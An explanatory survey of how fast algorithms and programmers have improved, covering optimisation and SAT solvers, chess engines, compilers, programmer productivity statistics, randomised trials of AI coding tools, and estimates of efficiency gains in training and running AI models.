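On problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 50 times as fast. That is a gain of 22% a year, or a doubling every three and a half years. This comparison excludes 149 of the 240 problems, which no old solver could solve in a full day on the modern PC. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve them.

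The factor of 50 leaves out those 149 problems, so it understates progress. But developers had tuned the newer solvers on these same problem sets. The newer solvers could also use up to eight processor cores, which saves time but not computation, so the gain in algorithmic efficiency is somewhat smaller than 50-fold.

Even so, 22% a year is far below Bixby's 80%, partly because the test starts after the burst of 1998. Bixby also had a commercial interest in large numbers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about a 21-year record of this kind, but adds that time limits had made the older solvers look faster than they were. Koch's team also has a commercial tie, because one member works for the company that sells the Xpress solver. The lower figure still seems safer for recent decades, because it rests on a direct comparison and not on guesses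 about unfinished runs.

Speedups also vary widely around the average. Koch and colleagues list problems that ran between 33 and 43,725 times as fast with new software and new hardware together. In the best case, the search tree shrank from 28,354 nodes to one. On another problem, the best new solver was 57 times as fast, but the slowest one's gain came only from the faster clock speed. Five problems from a 2003 collection remained unsolved in 2020.

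As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors. These chips suit dense blocks of arithmetic, whereas solvers usually handle matrices made up mostly of zeros. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) now counts graphics processors among the technologies driving the field. That gain will be hard to measure because a program from 2001 cannot run on a graphics processor, so a comparison with it mixes the gain from the algorithm with the gain from the chip.

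### Satisfiability solvers

Programs that solve satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, have competed in regular contests since 2002. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports a contest between newer software and newer hardware. One team had three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 Pentium III, and the other had three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved, including for the two combinations of software and hardware that were not part of the contest.

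| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine solved slightly more problems than old software on the new machine, 94 to 80. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solved it, the teams tied at 124. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as two decades of better chips. The number of problems solved can't be converted directly into a speed-up. But if the hardware gain was around 20-fold, as Koch and colleagues measured for a similar pair of machines, the algorithmic gain was about the same, or a doubling every four to five years.

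The table also shows that the two kinds of progress aren't independent. On the newer computer, the old solvers solved 27 more problems and the new ones 97 more. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved more problems than any other solver on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the best old solver solved on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern chips. So even when old and new solvers run on the same machine, the measured improvement depends somewhat on which machine is used.

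Much of the gain comes from one idea from the late 1990s. Older solvers guess a value, follow its consequences and back up when they reach a contradiction. Newer ones also find the cause of the contradiction and add a rule that prevents the same mistake elsewhere. Donald Knuth wrote plain versions of both methods. On the 2019 machine, the older method solved 4 of the 200 problems and the newer one solved 98. When another program simplified each formula first, they solved 45 and 104.

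Grace studied the contest results from 2007 to 2011 for 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests. The best solving time fell by 19% a year on average, which halves it in a little over three years. It fell by 13% a year in the first two years and 36% in the next two. This is one of the few cases of acceleration in the records, but it covers only two intervals, and the organisers changed computers before the last contest.

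Hand-picked problems give a very different impression of progress. In one collection that Grace reproduces, a 1994 solver took 311 seconds to solve a formula that a 1996 solver solved in 0.02 seconds. The same collection includes a formula that no solver from 1994 to 2008 managed to solve.

### Chess engines

Chess programs have no fixed answer to reach, so their developers measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. According to Grace, the best programs gained around 50 points a year for four decades, and by rough estimates, about half of that gain came from hardware.

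Converting rating points into efficiency requires knowing how many points a doubling of speed adds. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that searching one move deeper added about 200 points. By another estimate, searching one move deeper requires a sixfold increase in speed. Together these give about 77 points per doubling of speed, and chess programmers' rule of thumb is 60. If software contributed 25 points a year, it was worth a doubling of speed every two and a half to three years. The rate may have been faster at the highest ratings, where each doubling of speed adds fewer points.

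The growth was smooth from the 1960s until the mid-2000s and then became uneven. On equal hardware, the best engine of 2013 rated 256 points above the best of 2006, but nearly all of that came in a single jump in 2008, with one new version of the program Rybka. On a Swedish rating list the jump looks even larger, because the list's organisers switched to a faster computer at about the same time. (What this record implies about the returns to research is a separate matter.)

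### Compilers

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler is designed to produce instructions that run fast. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, partly in jest, that compiler advances double the speed of programs only every 18 years. He assumed that switching on a compiler's optimisations makes a program about four times as fast, and that those optimisations took 36 years of research to develop. A fourfold speedup is two doublings, or one every 18 years.

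In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) ran the experiment on a standard set of benchmark programs. Compiler optimisation made ordinary programs run 3.3 times as fast and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Over the 45 years since 1955, that is a doubling in speed about every 26 years for ordinary programs and every 15 for scientific ones. Scott contrasted this with hardware, which was then improving by 60% a year. A modern compiler does some optimising even with optimisation switched off, so the test misses part of the gain. It also compares only the start and end of the period, so it cannot show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

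A later blog post, also entitled *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared the 2010 and 2020 versions of the LLVM compiler on a graphics library. Most of the code ran 10–20% faster with the new version, though compiling it took twice as long. The post suggests revising the law to a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing. However, the post's author had already tuned the library by hand, which left the compiler less to improve.

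One defence of compiler research, reported in *moores law of code optimization* (2015), is that some optimisations eventually move into the chips, so their gains are counted as hardware improvements. The 18-year estimate could therefore be too pessimistic, but this effect seems unlikely to close a gap between 3% and 60% a year.

### Gains that programmers can collect only once

Large speed-ups don't always require new ideas. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, multiplied two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, starting with the few lines of Python that a beginner would write. They then improved the program step by step on the same 18-core machine:

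| Version | Running time | Speed-up over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | 1 |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11 |
| C | 9 minutes | 47 |
| C, using all cores | 70 seconds | 366 |
| Working in small blocks | 3.8 seconds | 6,727 |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 1.1 seconds | 23,224 |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 62,806 |

Every version performs the same 69 billion multiplications by the school method, so the savings come from how the computer carries them out. A C compiler works out how to execute each step before the program runs, whereas Python does this during the run. Splitting the matrices into blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory reduces the time the processor spends waiting for data, and vector instructions multiply several pairs of numbers at once.

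The 62,806-fold speedup is larger than the well-known 43,000-fold speedup for linear programming, and a good engineer could achieve it in weeks. But the final version already ran at about 40% of the machine's theoretical peak, so further work of this kind could make it at most two and a half times as fast on that computer.

*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* reports an informal test in which multiplying matrices of 1,000 rows and columns took over two minutes with simple Python loops and about 40 milliseconds with the widely used NumPy library, a speedup of about 3,000 times. Most people who multiply matrices got this speedup long ago without noticing, and anyone who already uses NumPy cannot get it again.

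Such gains are available because programmers often have priorities other than saving computing time. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) tells students that programmers trade performance for properties such as reliability and code that is easy to maintain. New slow programs keep creating room for more gains, but any one program speeds up sharply and then levels off. The backlog of cutting planes in 1998 was similar, since CPLEX's developers could draw on decades of published theory only once.

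### Comparing the rates

| Programs and source | Period | Speed-up | Doubling time | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.4 years | Fell to almost nothing until 2015 |
| Linear, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 6 years | Slower than before 2001 |
| Mixed-integer, Bixby | 1991–2007 | 29,530 | 1.1 years | Burst in 1998 |
| Mixed-integer, Bixby | 2009–2017 | 43 | 1.5 years | No clear change between versions |
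| Mixed-integer, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.5 years | Not measured |
| Satisfiability, Grace | 2007–2011 | 2.3 | 3.3 years | Rose |
| Satisfiability, Fichte and colleagues | about 2000–2019 | roughly 20 | 4–5 years | Not measured |
| Chess, Grace | about 1970–2013 | not measured directly | 2.5–3 years | Steady, then one jump |
| Compilers, Scott | 1955–2000 | 3.3 to 8.1 | 15–26 years | Not measured |
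| Compilers, 2022 blog post | 2010–2020 | about 1.15 | 50 years | Probably fell |

None of the longer records shows a rate that keeps rising. Progress in linear programming slowed sharply, and progress in compilers probably did too, while chess and mixed-integer programming come closest to steady exponential growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) says earlier research found a doubling every one to two years in many fields and stagnation in some. That seems too fast as a general rule, because the doubling times under two years in the table all come from Bixby, and other researchers' figures give two and a half years or more.

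Grace's 2013 survey, the first comparison across fields, also covered the board game Go, physics simulations and the factoring of large numbers. She concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Later work mostly supports that range. Counted in doublings, the software gain was about 70% of the hardware gain for linear programs and 130% for mixed-integer ones, based on figures from Koch and colleagues, and near 100% for satisfiability. Compilers are far below the range, at around 6% by Scott's numbers.

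Grace advised treating estimates from these fields as optimistic, because people write about algorithms that have improved a lot and build benchmarks where they expect progress. She trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, since competition organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

Whether progress appears to speed up or level off also depends on the measure. Doubling a chess program's speed adds a roughly constant number of Elo points but deepens its search by only a fraction of a level. Grace pointed out that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. For algorithmic efficiency the natural unit is computation saved, but this cannot be calculated when the old program never finishes. Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that took the old solvers between two hours and a day. If an old solver could not solve a problem in two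 hours, it usually could not solve it at all, so no finite speed-up describes the change to solving it in 104 seconds.

After that step, progress on a single problem tends to slow. Koch and colleagues describe a typical history in which a new algorithm makes a problem solvable, better algorithms and hardware speed up its solution for some years, and once the problem is easy, only hardware helps. In Grace's satisfiability data, solving times fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% for those that had taken less than one second. The smooth trend for a whole field therefore averages many curves that each flatten, like the stacked S-curves of computer hardware, and it lasts only while researchers keep making harder problems solvable.

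Keeping the trend going has probably also taken more and more work. Bixby looked for money to study linear programming software in 1987 and 1988 and found none. By the early 2020s at least three established companies had competing solvers, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists newer ones from Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo. Nobody has counted the researchers and programmers behind each doubling, and Grace found effort generally harder to measure than results. But if effort grew while the rate held steady or fell, each doubling took more work than the one before. Koch and colleagues saw signs of this in the solvers, where each new idea helps with a smaller share of the problems.

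## Whether programmers have become more productive

If each doubling of program speed takes more work than the last, programs can keep getting faster at the same rate only if more people do the work or each person gets more done. Programmer productivity is the amount of useful software a person produces per hour, and raising it can make the software slower. A team that writes in Python instead of C may finish more programs each year but need far more computation to run them.

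### What to count as output

Programmers' output is easiest to measure in lines of code. Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues object in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* that the count depends on layout and on the programming language, and that most software engineering doesn't directly involve code. A programmer who replaces 1,000 clumsy lines with 100 good ones has an output of minus 900 lines by this measure.

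Function points measure what a program does for its user, based on features such as its interfaces and the files it keeps. The count doesn't depend on the programming language. Premraj and colleagues consider function points the least bad option, but function points don't count work that users don't see directly, including work on efficiency. If a programmer makes a program run 1,000 times as fast without adding a feature, its function points stay the same.

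To measure output, economists usually adjust a company's sales for price changes. If sales double while the price of comparable software halves, output has quadrupled. The result depends heavily on the price index. Between 1987 and 1993, the index for software publishers in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Information* fell by 53%. Over the same years, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* hardly moved for software that organisations write for their own use. Prices for the two kinds of software may have diverged, but statisticians based the second index partly on programmers' wages, which hides gains in productivity. Publishers' official output per hour rose 5.2-fold in those six years, but would have risen only 2.5-fold if their price index had stayed flat.

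Sales also grow when a publisher sells more copies of the same program. Brooks (1986) points out in *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software is hard to build, that having n copies of a program in use effectively multiplies its developers' productivity by n. Society benefits from the extra copies, but they don't mean that programmers write software any faster.

### Four decades of data

The longest official series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Information*, gives output per hour at US software publishers. The growth rates below come from its yearly figures, and the last column shows them without the price adjustment.

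| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Yearly growth without price adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1998 | 27% | 14% |
| 1998–2016 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| 2016–2022 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Output per hour doubled about every three years at first, then took 18 years to double, and then stopped growing. Falling prices account for part of the early boom, but the slowdown is large in both columns.

Growth has since resumed, with gains of 6.9% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 12.9% in 2025, according to the latest revision of *Labor Productivity for Information*. The 2025 gain was the largest among the 30 service industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), as output rose 12.1% and hours fell slightly. The timing fits the spread of AI coding tools, but output per hour also reflects investment, management and purchased services, and publishers had a larger gain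 of 16% in 2004. The recent figures are also unsettled, since an earlier release put 2023 growth at only 0.5%.

Databases of individual projects avoid the problem of copies, and they show much less growth. Premraj and colleagues studied 602 projects at Finnish companies from 1978 to 2003. Average output rose by about a third, from 0.177 function points per hour in projects up to 1994 to 0.233 in those from 1997 onward. After adjusting for project type and business sector, they found that productivity improved until the early 1990s, worsened until about 1997, improved gently again and then levelled out. Without this adjustment, the improvement after 1992 disappeared, because banks and insurers, whose projects were the least productive, made up a growing share of the data. The sample isn't random and contains few projects from before the late 1980s.

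The consultancy QSM has a larger collection, of more than 10,000 business projects since 1980. QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* uses an index that combines a project's size, effort and duration. The index peaked in the 1990s, possibly because repairs for the year-2000 bug involved a lot of code and little design, and has been essentially flat since 2000. The average project in the 1980s took nearly twice as much effort as one today but delivered over 2.5 times as much new or changed code, so code per hour has fallen by a fifth or more.

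Programmers have probably improved more than this suggests. QSM's index tends to be higher for larger projects, and projects have shrunk. The index also leaves out code that a team reuses unchanged, although reuse is one of the main ways modern programmers save work. Still, neither database shows any sign of sustained exponential growth. Larger markets and falling prices must account for much of the 27-fold rise in publishers' output per hour between 1987 and 2022.

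### Brooks's argument for a ceiling

Brooks had predicted a slowdown of this kind. He divided the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, which come from the tools, and essential ones, which come from the problem itself. Translating a design into a computer's instructions is accidental work, while deciding exactly what the program should do, designing it and testing the design are essential. He argued that the great past advances had removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which let people write in terms closer to their own ideas, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most observers' estimates. Once the largest accidental difficulties are gone, removing the rest helps less.

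Suppose accidental work takes up a share a of the total time, and a new tool makes that work k times as fast. The whole job then becomes

1/((1 − a) + a/k)

times as fast. With a = 0.5, a tool that doubles the speed of accidental work makes the job 1.33 times as fast, a tenfold tool 1.82 times and a hundredfold tool 1.98 times. No tool of this kind can reach 2. The ceiling is 1/(1 − a), so a tenfold gain requires accidental work to fill more than nine-tenths of the time, which Brooks doubted. QSM's *Let's Get Serious About Productivity* cites an estimate that coding and unit testing make up 30% of the effort on a medium or large project. Doubling their speed would save 15% of the total, and eliminating them would make projects only 1.43 times as fast.

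Brooks concluded that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. Official output per hour at software publishers rose tenfold between 1987 and 1997. This doesn't refute him, because no single invention caused the rise and he had called the mass market the most profound long-run trend in the field. He also expected many smaller advances to add up to a tenfold improvement.

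The ceiling holds only if tools can't do the essential work. In 1986, when AI mostly meant programs that applied rules collected from human experts, Brooks expected little from it. He found it hard to imagine how automatic programming could spread beyond narrow, tidy problems. AI systems now routinely write programs for problems outside that range. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks, those without a clear specification, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results.

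AI tools can speed up some design and testing work that no earlier tool could, so the limit on how much tools can raise programmers' productivity has risen but not disappeared. Anthropic says Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals, and Brooks thought that deciding precisely what to build was the hardest single part of the job.

### Randomised trials of AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best early test of AI tools on real work. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

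The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The estimate of the slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, finds that a stricter method for small samples gives an interval that just includes zero. It also finds that AI added 24% to the developers' total hours, a measure that gives more weight to long tasks. The slowdown is therefore uncertain, and it applies to experts working on code they knew well with tools that are now old. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what happened is harder to dismiss, and it casts doubt on later estimates based on people's impressions.

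METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR considers these numbers unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they left some tasks out of the trial, and one said he or she avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has two 20-hour tasks, and AI would shorten the first to two hours but leave the second unchanged. If the developer submits only the second, the trial records no benefit, although AI would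 have cut the total from 40 hours to 22. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers also did other work while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. That is likely, but the trial cannot show how much larger it was. This kind of experiment will get harder as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to do half their tasks without AI.

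### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but on three questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. This difference would make sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but gain little value because the project hardly needed it.

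Looking back to March 2025, respondents put the value of their work at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. Around that time, the developers in the first trial worked more slowly with AI. These were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the survey probably overstates the gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply.

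### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's figures on its own engineers suggest a much larger change. The amount of code each engineer added to the company's shared codebase per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2024 level. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

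In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. He used the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. Kwa took β to be one half and assumed that AI had not helped with the other half. C rises eightfold and N stays the same, so Y rises by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83.

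This is more than the factor of 2 that Brooks's formula allows when half of the work is coding. Brooks was describing a fixed job, in which extra code is useless. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, extra code can partly replace other work, for example when a researcher tests five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Kwa argues that the eightfold rise is evidence against a strict ceiling. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, sensible researchers would at most have doubled their code and spent the saved time on other things.

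He also varied how easily code can replace other work, and the answer stayed between 2.75 and 3.07 over a wide range because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so eight times as much code means that AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which frees much more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers code nearly all day, and each hour only has to be about four times as productive.

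But the calculation makes two doubtful assumptions: that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold, and the gain in output to about 2.1-fold. Some of the remaining code is probably of little use, like the dashboard, and researchers may write more of it than they should because they enjoy it. The result also depends on β. If coding had taken up only 30% of researchers' time, as in QSM's estimate for ordinary projects, the gain would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9-fold. Correcting for wordier code too would lower it to about 1.6-fold.

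Kwa's best guess is a factor of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. AI also helps with work other than coding. If it makes that work 1.3 times as productive, his original estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. A factor of 1.5 to 2.5 seems most consistent with the evidence, because it allows for wordy and unneeded code and roughly matches what people in METR's survey said about value. This gain would apply only to researchers' output, and faster coding might not speed up research as a whole by the same factor.

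The code figures are also too recent to show whether productivity growth is speeding up or slowing down. According to Kwa, code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. It more than doubled in one quarter and then grew by 38%, while Anthropic's engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude could write it.

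## How fast AI models have become cheaper to train and run

The compute a model needs to reach a given score is a more direct measure of efficiency than the amount of code a company's researchers write, because they can write far more code without making its models more efficient. Most studies measure the compute used in training, in which a program adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until the model fits a large body of examples. A few measure the compute used in inference, which means running the finished model.

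### Two ways to measure training

The simpler method is to retrain models. A researcher picks a target, such as the accuracy of a well-known older model, then trains newer models and records how much compute each uses to reach it. Hernandez and Brown, who introduced this kind of measurement for AI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that it takes little extra work because every training run already produces a learning curve, which tracks the model's score during training. But retraining requires the code, the data and enough machines, which outsiders lack for the leading commercial models.

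The other method is to collect the scores, release dates and training compute of existing models and fit a curve in which the passing of time stands in for better algorithms. The simplest version is

C = k ln F + at + b

Here *C* is a capability score, *F* is training compute, *t* is time in years, and *k*, *a* and *b* are constants. A plot of *C* against ln *F* is a straight line with slope *k* that shifts up by *a* each year. The compute needed to reach a fixed *C* therefore falls by a factor of e^(*a*/*k*) each year.

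It is hard to separate k, the capability gained per unit of ln F, from a, the yearly gain at fixed compute, because training compute F has also grown over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a figure of 4.5-fold a year for growth in the training compute of leading models. At that rate, ln F rises by about 1.5 a year and capability rises by 1.5k + a. Only this sum can be measured from data on leading models. If the sum is 0.55 and k is 0.20, then a is 0.25 and efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year. If k is instead 0.12, then a is 0.37 and efficiency grows about 22-fold a year. Both values of k come from real families of models.

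The formula also assumes that k is the same for models of every size, which is false for scale-dependent algorithms, and that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The assumption that matters most for whether progress speeds up or levels off is that a is constant. A researcher who fits the formula therefore assumes steady exponential growth and can learn only its average rate.

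### Estimates from 2020 to 2024

Hernandez and Brown studied image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that by 2019, matching the performance of AlexNet, a model from 2012, took 97.7% less compute. That is a 44-fold gain in efficiency, or a doubling about every 15 months. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

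In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu fitted curves to results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. According to Tadepalli, they found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every 25 months gives a 10-fold gain in efficiency, while halving every 4 months gives a two-million-fold gain. The slower rate that Hernandez and Brown measured is well within the 95% interval.

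*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extended the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year (interval 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold).

That study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which one of its researchers later called "clearly false" in the essay on software progress for Epoch AI. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. The yearly gain would then be about 1.1-fold rather than 2.7-fold. A recalculation with newer data gave a similar central estimate, roughly threefold, but a wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

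### A common scale for many benchmarks

Fitting a curve requires a capability score that covers many years, but most benchmarks become too easy too soon to provide one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a constant for that benchmark and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's time-horizon model. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, 1,324 scores were enough to place 179 models on the scale. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. Leading models gained about 0.55 a year.

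To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same data and methods, so that differences within a family came from compute alone. Only three families had enough data, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average slope, k, was 0.168. Among leading models, excluding distilled ones, the value of a was 0.297 per year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

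This number depends heavily on the choice of family. Two of the families gave fourfold and fivefold gains, the third gave 20-fold, and their intervals together run from 1 (no gain) to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the third family differed so much. When they estimated k from all the models with known training compute, the estimated gain fell to 2.7-fold a year. That method probably underestimates the gain, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope includes some of the benefit of the algorithms. A standard regression that estimated k and a together from the same collection of scores gave 20-fold, about seven times as much.

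Ho and colleagues also tried a direct check that doesn't require a value of k. They found the first model to reach a narrow band of capability, then the later models that each reached it with less compute than any before. The trend among those models gives the yearly reduction in compute. Across ten overlapping bands, the reduction ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Each band contained at most a dozen models, so one unusual pair can distort the result. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly reduction to a full year gives a 5¹²-fold reduction, or about 244 million-fold.

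### Why the estimates differ, and the role of better data

Epoch AI attributes most of the disagreement to a lack of good data. Many developers do not publish their training compute, and those that do have released too few comparable models to establish a precise trend. Some developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. Most of the studies capture little of post-training, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant or a reasoner. This omission has become more serious because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more compute for each answer.

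The essay's best guess, which counts post-training, is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. One of its supporting examples suggests a lower figure, two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

A tenfold gain each year is also hard to reconcile with the models' designs. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests that some algorithms help more as training runs get larger, and that much of the gain comes from better data. These explanations may both be true.

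Developers trained early language models on text scraped from the web with little sorting. They now filter that text, choose the mixture of subjects, and add synthetic text written by other models. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so a study that counts only the smaller model's compute records a 33-fold gain, even though someone starting from nothing would have to train both models.

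Distillation alone doesn't seem to explain the high estimates. When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back into their data, the estimated yearly gain fell from sixfold to about fivefold. But they could only exclude models that outsiders know or suspect to be distilled, and developers often keep distillation secret.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post by Hans Gundlach of MIT, tries to separate the quality of data from how developers use it. It compares the original GPT-2 models of 2019 with later copies that the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained on filtered text. The original models probably processed about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Karpathy's copy of the smallest model matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, after fewer than 10 billion tokens. That looks like a tenfold gain from better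 data.

But OpenAI had probably shown GPT-2 the same text many times, and it trained the smallest model far more than was efficient for its size. Correcting these choices saves compute even if the text stays the same. Gundlach guesses that better text alone accounts for a factor of two to four. The filtered text also resembles HellaSwag's questions, which may raise scores on that test. He finds it more plausible that data accounts for most of the progress on specialised tests, such as those in advanced mathematics.

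Better data counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, but companies can buy much of that data. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If data accounts for a large share of the gains, the pace of those gains depends on budgets as well as new ideas.

### The cost of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Companies rarely disclose how much compute a model uses to answer a question, but they publish prices, so the study multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer.

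The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

Part of any price cut comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers cannot charge much more than their costs. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Hardware costs had been falling by 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. Dividing by that factor leaves a yearly gain of about 3.2-fold from algorithms, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold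 to 6.8-fold on the science questions.

This is close to the 2.7-fold yearly gain in training but is a less direct measure. It covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For all open-weight models, the figure on the science questions was 0.85, a slight loss of efficiency, though the interval extends to a 1.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers of the other models may have had other aims, such as speed. They also cite an experiment on energy use that held hardware constant and found a 3.1-fold improvement between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year.

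Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. Tadepalli cites a rule of thumb that using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference by a factor of about ten. A falling price may therefore reflect a shift of compute from running models to training them.

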